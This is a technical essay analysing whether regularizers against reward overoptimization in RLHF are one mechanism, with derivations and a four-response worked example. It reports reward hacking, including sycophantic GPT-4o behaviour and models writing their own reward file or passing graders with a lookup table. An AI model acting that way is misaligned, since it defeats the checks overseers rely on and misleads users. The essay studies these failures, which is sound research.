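# Are the regularizers against reward overoptimization the same mechanism?

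## What reward overoptimization is and six ways of restraining it

Reward overoptimization is a failure that occurs when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on an imperfect measure of quality. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. At first the responses improve as the reward rises, but past some point they get worse while the reward keeps rising.

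Developers have six common ways of holding training back from that point: a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the KL penalty), a bonus for staying varied (the entropy bonus), a penalty on length, an ensemble of reward models instead of a single one, a penalty on the network's hidden states, and early stopping. All six serve to prevent the same decline, which raises the question of whether they are one mechanism even though they have little in common on paper. If two of them do the same thing, a developer who already uses one gains little by adding the other.

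### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that drives training, and the true reward is what the designers actually want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of proxy. A rule-based check compares a final answer with a known correct one. A judge model is a second language model given grading instructions. A reward model, the classic source of overoptimization, is a neural network trained on human preferences.

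To build a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train the reward model r to predict that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₀ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The responses in these comparisons usually come from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning changes what the language model writes, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and nobody has checked its scores on such text. A response with high proxy reward and low true reward is called a hack.

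Overoptimization differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized model scores better even on fresh prompts, but the score is a flawed measure.

Lambert's main example is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later. Its training included a reward model that had learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the other rewards. As a result, the model would validate nearly anything, including one user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Before release, the update had done well on benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons had preferred it. Some expert testers had said that it felt off, but OpenAI's release tests did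 not cover sycophancy.

### The gold-reward-model experiment

Nobody has a curve of true reward over the course of training in a case like GPT-4o, because having people rate thousands of responses at every stage would cost far too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward.

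The experimenters used the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, to score pairs of responses, and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons. They held back a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, against a single proxy. As training went on, they scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model, but they didn't use the gold score to train it.

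They plotted both scores against the distance that the language model had travelled. For this it helps to see the language model as a policy, π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference model, π₀, is a fixed policy, usually the one that training starts from. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between them is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y from π, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

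The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution. A response that the policy gives a thousand times as often as the reference model does has a log ratio of 6.9. The divergence is the average of these log ratios, with each response weighted by how often the policy gives it. Lambert calls this direction of the divergence the reverse KL and other papers call it the forward KL, but the formula is the same.

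Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. In their fits a could stay the same for every size of proxy, while b shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model moves the peak further out and makes it higher. More comparison data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance at any size. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. With 6 billion parameters in place of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

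They also tried best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which moves the resulting policy a distance of log n − (n − 1)/n from the reference model. Here the gold score followed d · (a − b · d), with different constants. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

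The gold model is itself a reward model with the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so the experiment measures how the proxies depart from it. The gold model surely differs from what people want in some places, and the gold curve doesn't show those differences. Work that builds on this design has the same limit. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and that stronger ones might break the trend.

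### The six restraints

In the table, "average" means the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and β, η and λ are weights that the developer chooses.

| Restraint | Definition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Maximize the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀) | Probabilities under the policy and the reference model |
| Entropy bonus | Maximize the average of r(x, y), plus η · H(π), where H(π) is the average of −log π(y given x) | The policy's probabilities alone |
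| Length penalty | Replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) | The text |
| Reward ensemble | Replace r by the lowest of several scores r₁, …, r_k, or by their mean minus λ times their spread | Several reward models |
| Hidden-state penalty | Replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) − λ · g(h), where h is the network's activations on x and y and g turns them into one number | Activations inside the network |
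| Early stopping | Keep the policy from the first step at which a chosen signal crosses a threshold | The stopping signal |

The trainer estimates the KL penalty from sampled responses rather than summing over every possible response. For each sample, it subtracts the log probability under the reference model from the log probability under the policy. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the trainer can apply the penalty at each token and give the reward at the end, as Bista (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) warns that differentiating the log ratio on fixed samples does not in general give the gradient of the KL divergence. When the samples come from the current policy, that derivative averages to zero, so a penalty implemented this way does not, on average,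 pull the policy toward the reference model.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy is, and the same paper distinguishes two versions of it. Response entropy, H(π) in the table, is the sum of the uncertainty at each token in the response. Many training programs report the average per token instead. Other things being equal, a bonus on the sum favours longer responses, while a bonus on the average doesn't necessarily do so. Neither quantity alone is enough to tell whether the likely responses are correct.

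If the reward models stay fixed, the length penalty and the ensemble are both response-level penalties, meaning they depend only on the prompt and the response, so a developer could make them part of the reward itself. The ensemble is also a form of pessimism, since it scores a response below its estimated reward when the estimate is uncertain. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus, by contrast, penalize the same response more as the policy becomes more likely to produce it. A penalty on hidden states, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, is a response-level penalty if the states come from a frozen network. If they come from the policy itself, the penalty on the same text can change as the policy's weights change.

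Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged, and its success depends on the signal used to decide when to stop. That signal can be a number of steps, a KL divergence budget or a score on a held-out test. Lambert describes a design from Anthropic that could supply one. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, ran reinforcement learning against one model and scored the policy with both. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign of overoptimization, but an imperfect one, because two models trained on similar data may share mistakes.

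There are methods beyond these six. For example, Ackermann and colleagues penalize the size of the training gradient because they think reward hacks occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward.

### What current training recipes use

The KL penalty is still standard when the proxy is a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a frequently revised textbook, says that most such implementations include it as of 2026. But the way developers set its weight, β, has changed. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* begins the history with Ziegler and colleagues, who in 2019 chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller raise or lower β by up to 2 percent per update to stay near it. Developers now mostly pick a small fixed value, such as the 0.05 in the open-source training code open-instruct.

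With rule-based rewards, however, many developers have dropped the penalty on the grounds that it slows training and may not improve the result. Ackermann and colleagues cite the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on GLM-4.5's successor, reports removing the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Some of the rewards at that stage come from judge models, one of the settings where Ackermann and colleagues expect hacking without the penalty. For general conversation, *GLM-5* describes combining rules, reward models and judge-like models, because reward models alone are easier to exploit. This resembles an ensemble, but its members are of different kinds and their disagreement does not count against a response.

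Two papers from November 2026 also describe training without a KL penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* lists two successful reasoning recipes, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that omit the penalty and rely on clipping, which limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. It also describes recipes with reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the reference model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports a puzzle-game experiment that uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

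Lambert adds a reason that has little to do with hacking. Models are now trained to take long series of actions with software tools, and this training tends to break down because the policy drifts from the slightly different copy of itself that generates the training text. *GLM-5* therefore discards tokens whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the generating software and the training software. When Lambert and others tested a small KL penalty in their recipe for training such models, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out.

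*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.0005 for two of its expert models, along with penalties on tool calls. The developers also put a good deal of work into repairing the reward itself. In early tasks, the model ran with full administrator rights in the same environment as its grader, so it could write its own reward file. The developers removed those rights and sealed the file, and later audits found no more exploits of that class. Other graders checked only a fixed sample of cases, so a lookup table with 25 entries was enough for full marks. Rule-based rewards are harder to fool than reward models, as Lambert says, but these cases show that they can be hacked too.

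The decline of the KL penalty is weak evidence about whether it protects against reward hacking, because developers have mostly dropped it where they trust the reward more, and partly for speed and stability.

### Three senses of "the same"

Whether two restraints are "the same" depends on what has to match, and it is easy to slide from one meaning to another.

Two of these methods may have the same optimal policy, meaning that for some choice of their weights, the policy that maximizes one method's restrained objective also maximizes the other's. We can determine this with algebra. Early stopping has no objective of its own, so we compare the policy at the stopping point with the optimum of another method.

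The restraints may give the same true reward at a given distance from the reference model. An experimenter can test this by plotting true reward against KL divergence for each restraint and checking whether the curves coincide. Gao and colleagues did so for the KL penalty and found that it acted like early stopping, though they cautioned that the result might depend on their settings. The conclusion can also depend on the horizontal axis. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, but the two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward.

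Or the two restraints may fail on the same errors. To test this, one can take a particular flaw in the proxy, such as a bias toward long answers or one strange string with an enormous score, and check whether the policy exploits it under both restraints.

If two restraints share an optimal policy and training reaches it, they agree in the other senses too, but the reverse does not hold. Two policies can be equally far from the reference model and earn equal true reward while favouring quite different responses. Two restraints can fail to prevent the same hack and have little else in common.

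### An example with four responses

A small example makes it possible to check such claims by hand. Take one prompt, and suppose that only four responses to it exist.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0.609 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, good | 0.300 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| C, padded | 0.090 | 1.5 | 0 | 400 |
| D, rare exploit | 0.001 | 4 | −1 | 100 |

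B is the response the designers want. C is fairly common and scores well only because the proxy overrates length. The reference model writes D once in a thousand tries, and D has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward of the four.

The proxy reward is the average of three reward models' scores. The models agree on A, B and C, but they give D scores of 12, 0 and 0, so D's proxy reward of 4 comes entirely from one faulty model.

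Before training, the policy is the reference model. Its true reward is 0.609 · 0 + 0.300 · 1 + 0.090 · 0 + 0.001 · (−1) = 0.299.

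## The view that all of them limit distance from the starting model

On one view, all six restraints work by keeping the policy from ending up far from the starting model. The reward model was trained on responses from the starting model, so its worst errors tend to be on responses that the starting model seldom writes. The policy has to move a long way before it writes such responses often, so anything that limits how far it moves should prevent it from exploiting those errors, whether or not the objective includes a KL penalty. Lambert notes that many regularizers other than the KL penalty have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared from the next. This would make sense if they added little to a KL penalty, although developers also drop things just to keep a training recipe simple.

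The main support for the view is algebraic. The best policy under a KL penalty has a short formula, and one can rewrite early stopping, the entropy bonus and every response-level penalty as some kind of KL penalty.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The KL-penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where both sums run over all responses y. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

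J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the product π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to one over the responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

π* is the unique optimum because Z does not depend on the policy and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions match. The last line also shows that any increase in the penalized objective moves the policy closer to π* in KL divergence, even if the policy never reaches it.

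*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal log probability of a response as its reference log probability plus r(y)/β plus a constant. If one response has a reward one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of exp(1/β). If their rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response the reference model never gives stays impossible whatever its reward, because moving any probability onto it would make the penalty infinite.

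### The reading as Bayesian inference

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, where the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, normalized. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the penalty. The reference model is the prior. The evidence is a statement that the response is good, and its likelihood given response y is exp(r(y)/β). This is a probability only if the rewards are zero or negative, but subtracting the same constant from every reward can ensure that without changing the optimum. The posterior is then π*, and training with a KL penalty approximates it, a method known in statistics as variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for the whole sequence of states that an agent passes through, and notes that it was already known from earlier work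 on control.

On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent rater had given every response the same verdict as the first. But there is only one reward model, so a small β counts its score many times. At β = 0 the update is infinite, and the observation becomes "absolute truth", in the words of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023).

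Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL term is what makes this kind of training work. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or splits it among several if they tie. This collapse would happen even if the reward were perfect. Generative distributional control, which minimizes a KL divergence to a target distribution but isn't reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They conclude that the success comes from minimizing divergence and has little to do with maximizing reward.

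That is good evidence that a KL penalty preserves fluency and variety. It is weaker evidence about overoptimization, because Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and mention its exploitable errors only as a limitation. A correct Bayesian update will still lead to a bad posterior if the reward model it uses as evidence is wrong.

They also admit that their account doesn't explain Bai and colleagues' finding that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* does explain the beginning of such a curve. When 1/β is small, the gain in average reward is about V/β, where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model, and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2V · KL). But this approximation only holds near the start, and Bai and colleagues saw the pattern throughout training.

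### The example under a KL penalty

The four-response example applies the formula to a flawed reward. For each value of 1/β, it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the sum of these products.

| 1/β | A, plain | B, good | C, padded | D, exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.609 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0 |
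| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.380 | 0.146 | 0.006 | 0.622 | 0.374 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.214 | 0.029 | 0.871 | 0.404 | 0.238 |
| 1.5 | 0.190 | 0.419 | 0.266 | 0.126 | 1.320 | 0.293 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.391 | 2.213 | −0.100 | 2.396 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, while the true reward rises from 0.299 to 0.404 and then falls below zero. The true reward peaks at 0.405, between two listed values, where 1/β is about 0.93. At first the policy mostly moves probability from the plain response A to the good response B, and D has little effect because it is so rare in the reference model. But each increase of 0.5 in 1/β multiplies the odds of D against B by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and D becomes more likely than B when 1/β reaches 1.9.

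In general, as 1/β grows, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. The average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward, which can't be negative, so the average never falls. The average true reward starts to fall when the covariance becomes negative. In the example, the covariance is positive at the reference model and becomes negative once D is common enough to outweigh the other responses.

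The table also shows why limiting distance might work without anyone knowing where the errors are. If the reference model gives a response with probability p and the policy gives it with probability q, then the KL divergence is at least

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

A policy with a KL divergence of 0.238, the value at β = 1, can therefore give D at most about 7 percent of the time, whatever D's reward. The same limit applies to every other response that is equally rare in the reference model, including hacks that nobody has noticed yet. The limit is much looser for flaws that are already common. C starts at 9 percent and could reach about 34 percent at the same KL divergence.

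### Early stopping as a KL penalty

Early stopping doesn't change the objective, so the argument that it amounts to a KL penalty has to go through the path that training takes. The cleanest case is mirror descent, in which training proceeds in steps and each step maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty to the policy of the step before:

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes (average of r) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t).

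Here η is the step size. (The earlier table of restraints used η for the weight of the entropy bonus, which will be α from now on.) Each step is the KL-penalized problem solved earlier, with the current policy π_t as the reference and 1/η in place of β, so its solution is proportional to π_t(y) · exp(η · r(y)).

Starting from the reference model, one step gives π₀(y) · exp(η · r(y)), up to normalization. The next step multiplies this by exp(η · r(y)) again. After t steps,

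π_t(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(η · t · r(y)).

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves by induction that t steps of size η produce the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β = 1/(ηt). Stopping after t steps is therefore equivalent to training to the end with that penalty. If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηt.

With η = 0.5, the table's rows are therefore also the reference model and the policies after one, two, three and four training steps. Stopping after two steps gives a true reward of 0.404, the same as a KL penalty with β = 1, and two more steps lower it to −0.100. In Bayesian terms, each step updates on the same evidence again, as if it were new.

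The paper also proves that along this path the probability of the highest-reward responses never falls, and that after t steps the shortfall from the maximum reward is at most log C / (ηt). Here C is the average over prompts of one divided by the reference model's probability of giving a highest-reward response. This guarantee is reassuring if the reward is perfect, but in the example the highest-reward response is D, the hack, so C is 1,000 and the theorem implies that training will end in the hack unless it is stopped.

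The link between stopping time and strength of regularization also appears outside language models. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses mirror descent to estimate the weights of a statistical mixture. At convergence, the method returns the weights that best fit the observed sequence, which are a worse estimate than the Bayesian average. Stopping early gives an estimate much closer to that average, and the paper's proposed explanation is that the steps approximately follow the solutions of an entropy-regularized problem. For language models, the steps follow the KL-regularized solutions exactly, because the average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and every step therefore multiplies a given response's probability by the same factor before normalization. If developers retrain the reward model partway through, the policy ends at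 the KL-regularized optimum for an average of the old and new rewards, weighted by the number of steps spent on each.

The identity also assumes that each step finds its exact optimum. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) proves a convergence result for exact mirror descent but cautions that it doesn't automatically apply to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm that works from samples and clips its updates. Ackermann and colleagues similarly argue that k rounds of training with a reference reset between rounds have the same optimum as a single penalty of weight β/k. In their experiments, the proxy reward was consistent with this, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, so real training can depart from the identity in ways that affect the true reward.

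Finally, the policy must be free to give each response any probability. Changing a neural network's weights affects many responses at once, and there may be no setting of the weights that produces π*. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* works out exactly when this happens for policies whose log probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features of the prompt and response. Such a policy can equal π* only if the reward is linear in the same features, apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone. Otherwise, a run with a KL penalty and a run of mirror descent steps each reach an approximation, and there is no reason to expect the two approximations to agree.

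### An entropy bonus as distance from the uniform distribution

The rewriting of the entropy bonus takes two lines. Suppose that there are N possible responses, which is a finite number if they have a maximum length, and let u be the uniform distribution that gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ u) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (1/N)] = log N − H(π),

and so H(π) = log N − KL(π ‖ u). The same thing follows from two textbook facts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026): cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, and the uniform distribution's entropy is the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Since log N is a constant, a bonus of α · H(π) has the same effect as a penalty of α · KL(π ‖ u). Used alone, it leads to a policy proportional to exp(r(y)/α).

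In practice a developer may use an entropy bonus along with a KL penalty, and then the two merge. *Path-Space Mirror Descent for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning under the Generalized Schrödinger Bridge* (2026), which is about policies that generate an action along a random path, shows that two KL penalties to different references equal one KL penalty to a blend of them. The new weight is the sum of the old ones. The blend is a weighted geometric mean, in which each reference counts in proportion to its own penalty's weight. When one of the references is uniform it contributes only a constant factor, so a KL penalty of weight β plus an entropy bonus of weight α is a KL penalty of weight α + β to a reference proportional to

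π₀(y)^(β/(α+β)).

The exponent is less than one, so the blended reference is a flattened version of the starting model. With α = β, a response that was 100 times as likely as another under the starting model becomes 10 times as likely.

These identities hold for every policy, so they don't require exact optimization or an unrestricted network. They do require the entropy of the whole response, because a bonus on the average entropy per token is not a constant minus the KL divergence to u. Since u is a source of random strings and not the starting model, staying close to it may protect much less.

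### Response-level penalties as a changed reference

The length penalty and the ensemble seem harder to bring under this view, since neither involves a reference model. But suppose that training already uses a KL penalty, and let c(y) be any response-level penalty. For a length penalty, c(y) is λ times the number of tokens. For an ensemble that takes the lowest score, it is the average score minus the lowest. The objective is now

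average of [r(y) − c(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Write c(y) as −β · log exp(−c(y)/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term:

average of r(y) − β · average of log [π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(−c(y)/β))].

Dividing π₀(y) · exp(−c(y)/β) by its sum Z′ gives a new distribution π₀′, and the objective becomes

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀′) + β · log Z′.

The last term is a constant, so subtracting the penalty from the reward is the same as keeping the original reward and multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(−c(y)/β), then normalizing.

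In the example, with β = 1 and a penalty of 0.005 per token, C loses 2 points because it has 400 tokens, while the others lose half a point each. This has the same effect as replacing the reference model with one that gives C about 2 percent of the time instead of 9. If the developer instead uses the lowest of the three reward models' scores, D loses 4 points and no other score changes. This has the same effect as using a reference model that writes D about twice in 100,000 tries instead of once in 1,000.

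Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case of a dialogue system that must never curse. One can multiply the reference model's probability of each response by zero if the response contains a curse word and by one otherwise, which amounts to an infinite penalty on cursing. The remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, so the model stays as fluent as before.

Like the entropy identity, this one holds for every policy, including one that has not reached the optimum. It requires a fixed β, because the new reference depends on β. At β = 0.5, the same length penalty corresponds to a reference that gives C only 0.5 percent of the time. A controller that adjusts β during training would change the equivalent reference with every adjustment. Early stopping has the same complication, since its equivalent β falls with each step.

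The penalty must also not depend on the policy's own parameters, which rules out a penalty on the policy's hidden states. With such a penalty, c(y) would change as the policy learned, so no fixed reference model could describe its effect. Training could lower the penalty by changing how the network represents a response, without making the response any less likely.

Even within these limits, the result supports the view less than it may seem to, because the algebra works for any c(y). A bonus for rudeness can also be written as a change of reference. One can even move the whole reward into the reference, which then becomes π*, and describe training as only keeping the policy close to π*. The identity shows that a length penalty, when combined with a KL penalty, keeps the policy near a model other than the starting model. If the reward were the same for every response, a KL penalty alone would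 leave the policy where it began, and adding a length penalty would push it away, toward shorter answers. For these penalties, the view holds only in a looser form, in which the developer first corrects the starting model and then limits the distance from the corrected version.

### Explicit and implicit restraint

Some of the support for this view comes from experiments. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model trained with reinforcement learning still behaves like a text predictor that has updated on new evidence. Korbak and colleagues' result suggests that it would if training uses a KL penalty. But many runs have no such penalty, so Hubinger and colleagues asked how much it matters whether the restraint is explicit.

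They concluded that the form of the restraint probably matters little, as long as there is one. They based this on Gao and colleagues' finding that an explicit penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the true reward. They counted stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit KL restraint, along with PPO's limit on how far each update moves the policy, which resembles a mirror descent step.

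Lambert describes a third candidate. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own responses, which are by definition ones it already gives fairly often, so each update tends to change the policy only slightly. In experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, models trained this way stayed closer to the starting model than models trained on fixed example answers, and forgot less of what they had known. This tendency to stay close helps explain how recipes without a KL penalty can work. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, but forgetting old skills is a different kind of damage from exploiting a flawed reward.

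Hubinger and colleagues did not believe that the formal result about Bayesian inference holds for the implicit restraints. They also noted that if the penalized runs earned more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, they must have learned a different policy from the unpenalized runs. Among all policies at a given KL divergence from the reference model, the tilted policy π* has the highest proxy reward, so some of the unpenalized runs' distance came from changes that didn't raise proxy reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, explicit and implicit restraint therefore led to the same true reward at a given distance, but through different policies.

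Mode collapse is another sign that training does not reach the optimum the formula gives. The model learns one way of earning a high reward and stops using others that are just as good. This could not happen at the exact optimum, because two responses with equal rewards would keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

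## The view that all of them hedge against errors in the reward

A second view is that the regularizers all hedge against errors in the proxy reward. The proxy is only an estimate, so a cautious developer would accept a lower proxy reward in exchange for a policy that still does reasonably well if the estimate is wrong. On this view, distance from the starting model matters only because the proxy is less reliable far from it.

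*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the KL penalty, extending work that goes back to Ortega and Lee in 2014. It shows that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is the same as maximizing the worst average reward that an imaginary adversary can cause by changing the rewards within a certain budget.

### The adversary behind a KL penalty

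Take a single prompt. The developer chooses a policy π, and the adversary then lowers the reward of each response y by an amount d(y). A negative d(y) raises the reward. The adversary may choose any amounts that satisfy

Σ π₀(y) · exp(d(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Brekelmans and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here. The reference probabilities sum to one, so the adversary uses up the budget even if it changes no reward. It therefore can't lower one reward without raising another.

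To find the adversary's best choice, write q(y) for π₀(y) · exp(d(y)/β). The budget says that q sums to at most one, and d(y) equals β · log [q(y)/π₀(y)]. The average reward that the policy loses is then

Σ π(y) · d(y) = β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y)/q(y)].

The last sum has the form of a KL divergence between π and q. It is never negative, and it is zero when q = π. The adversary does the most damage by choosing

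d(y) = β · log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

which costs the policy exactly β · KL(π ‖ π₀). What remains is the average reward minus the KL penalty, the J(π) of the previous section. J(π) is therefore a floor, in the sense that no change of reward within the budget can push the policy's average below it, and training with a KL penalty raises that floor.

The adversary takes reward away from responses the policy has made more likely and adds it to responses the policy has made less likely. At the optimum π*, the formula gives d(y) = r(y) − β · log Z, so every response ends up with the same reward, β · log Z. The developer then gains nothing by moving probability from one response to another, as in any equilibrium. In the four-response example with β = 1, this reward is 0.633. The adversary takes 0.37 from B, 0.87 from C and 3.37 from D, and adds 0.63 to A.

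The adversary lowers the reward for B even though B's proxy reward is correct. Brekelmans and colleagues show something similar in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is one step from the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. Nobody who built that grid would suspect such an error. The adversary lowers the reward for whatever the policy has come to prefer, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

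### Whether real errors fit the budget

The floor holds only for errors within the adversary's budget. In the example, the proxy overrates C by 1.5 and D by 5 and is right about A and B. With β = 1, these errors bring the sum in the constraint to 0.909 + 0.403 + 0.148 = 1.46, which is over the limit. The policy's true reward is 0.404, well below the floor of 0.633. Changing β doesn't help, because overestimates with no underestimates to balance them exceed the budget at every β.

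Part of the trouble is only the choice of zero point. Reward models learn from comparisons, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing that matters. If we subtract

c = β · log Σ π₀(y) · exp(d(y)/β)

from every d(y), the errors fit the budget exactly, and the floor on the true reward becomes J(π) − c. With β = 1 that is 0.633 − 0.379 = 0.254. This is a valid floor but a useless one, since the reference model already has a true reward of 0.299. With β = 2 the floor is 0.315, so the developer would be sure of a small improvement. A strong enough KL penalty does insure against these errors, but to know what is strong enough the developer needs some idea of how large the errors are and how often the reference model writes the responses concerned. The theorem can't supply that.

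Where early stopping matches a KL penalty, it can also be interpreted as a hedge against errors in the reward. However, the equivalent penalty coefficient β falls as training continues, so the hedge weakens with every step.

An entropy bonus of weight α also has an adversary, with the uniform distribution u in place of π₀. This adversary can lower the reward of any response by at most α · log N, where N is the number of possible responses. Under a KL penalty, the limit is β · log [1/π₀(y)], which is higher for responses that the reference model rarely gives. The reward model had the least data on these responses, and only the KL adversary can lower their rewards by more than those of other responses.

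Brekelmans and colleagues point out that, in the entropy case, some earlier work left the uniform distribution out of the constraint, which then reads Σ exp(d(y)/α) ≤ 1. The worst d(y) becomes α · log π(y), which is never positive, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and the policy is hedged only against rewards that are higher than expected. One earlier paper concluded that a stronger entropy bonus might make a policy less robust. The objectives with and without the uniform distribution differ by a constant and have the same optimal policy, but they correspond to different sets of reward errors. The policy alone therefore doesn't determine which errors it hedges against.

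### One formula for reward ensembles

With an ensemble, the adversary can exploit actual disagreement between reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of each response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give equal weight to each model's score. The adversary may replace p by another distribution Q but has to pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) to do so. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

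min over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)] = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. This is the KL-penalized problem again with the sign of the reward reversed. The worst Q is p reweighted by exp(−r/β), so low scores count for more.

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing p, and the formula gives the mean of the scores. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all its weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is Gaussian, the result is exactly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Coste and colleagues earlier tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance as three separate rules for combining an ensemble. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases of this formula.

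The rules can give very different values for the same response. For response D, which scores 12, 0 and 0, the exact formula at β = 1 gives −log [(e^(−12) + 1 + 1)/3], or about 0.41. The sample variance is (64 + 16 + 16)/2 = 48, so the variance rule gives 4 − 24 = −20.

| Rule, with β = 1 | Effective reward of D |
|---|---|
| Mean | 4 |
| Exact pessimistic formula | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | −20 |

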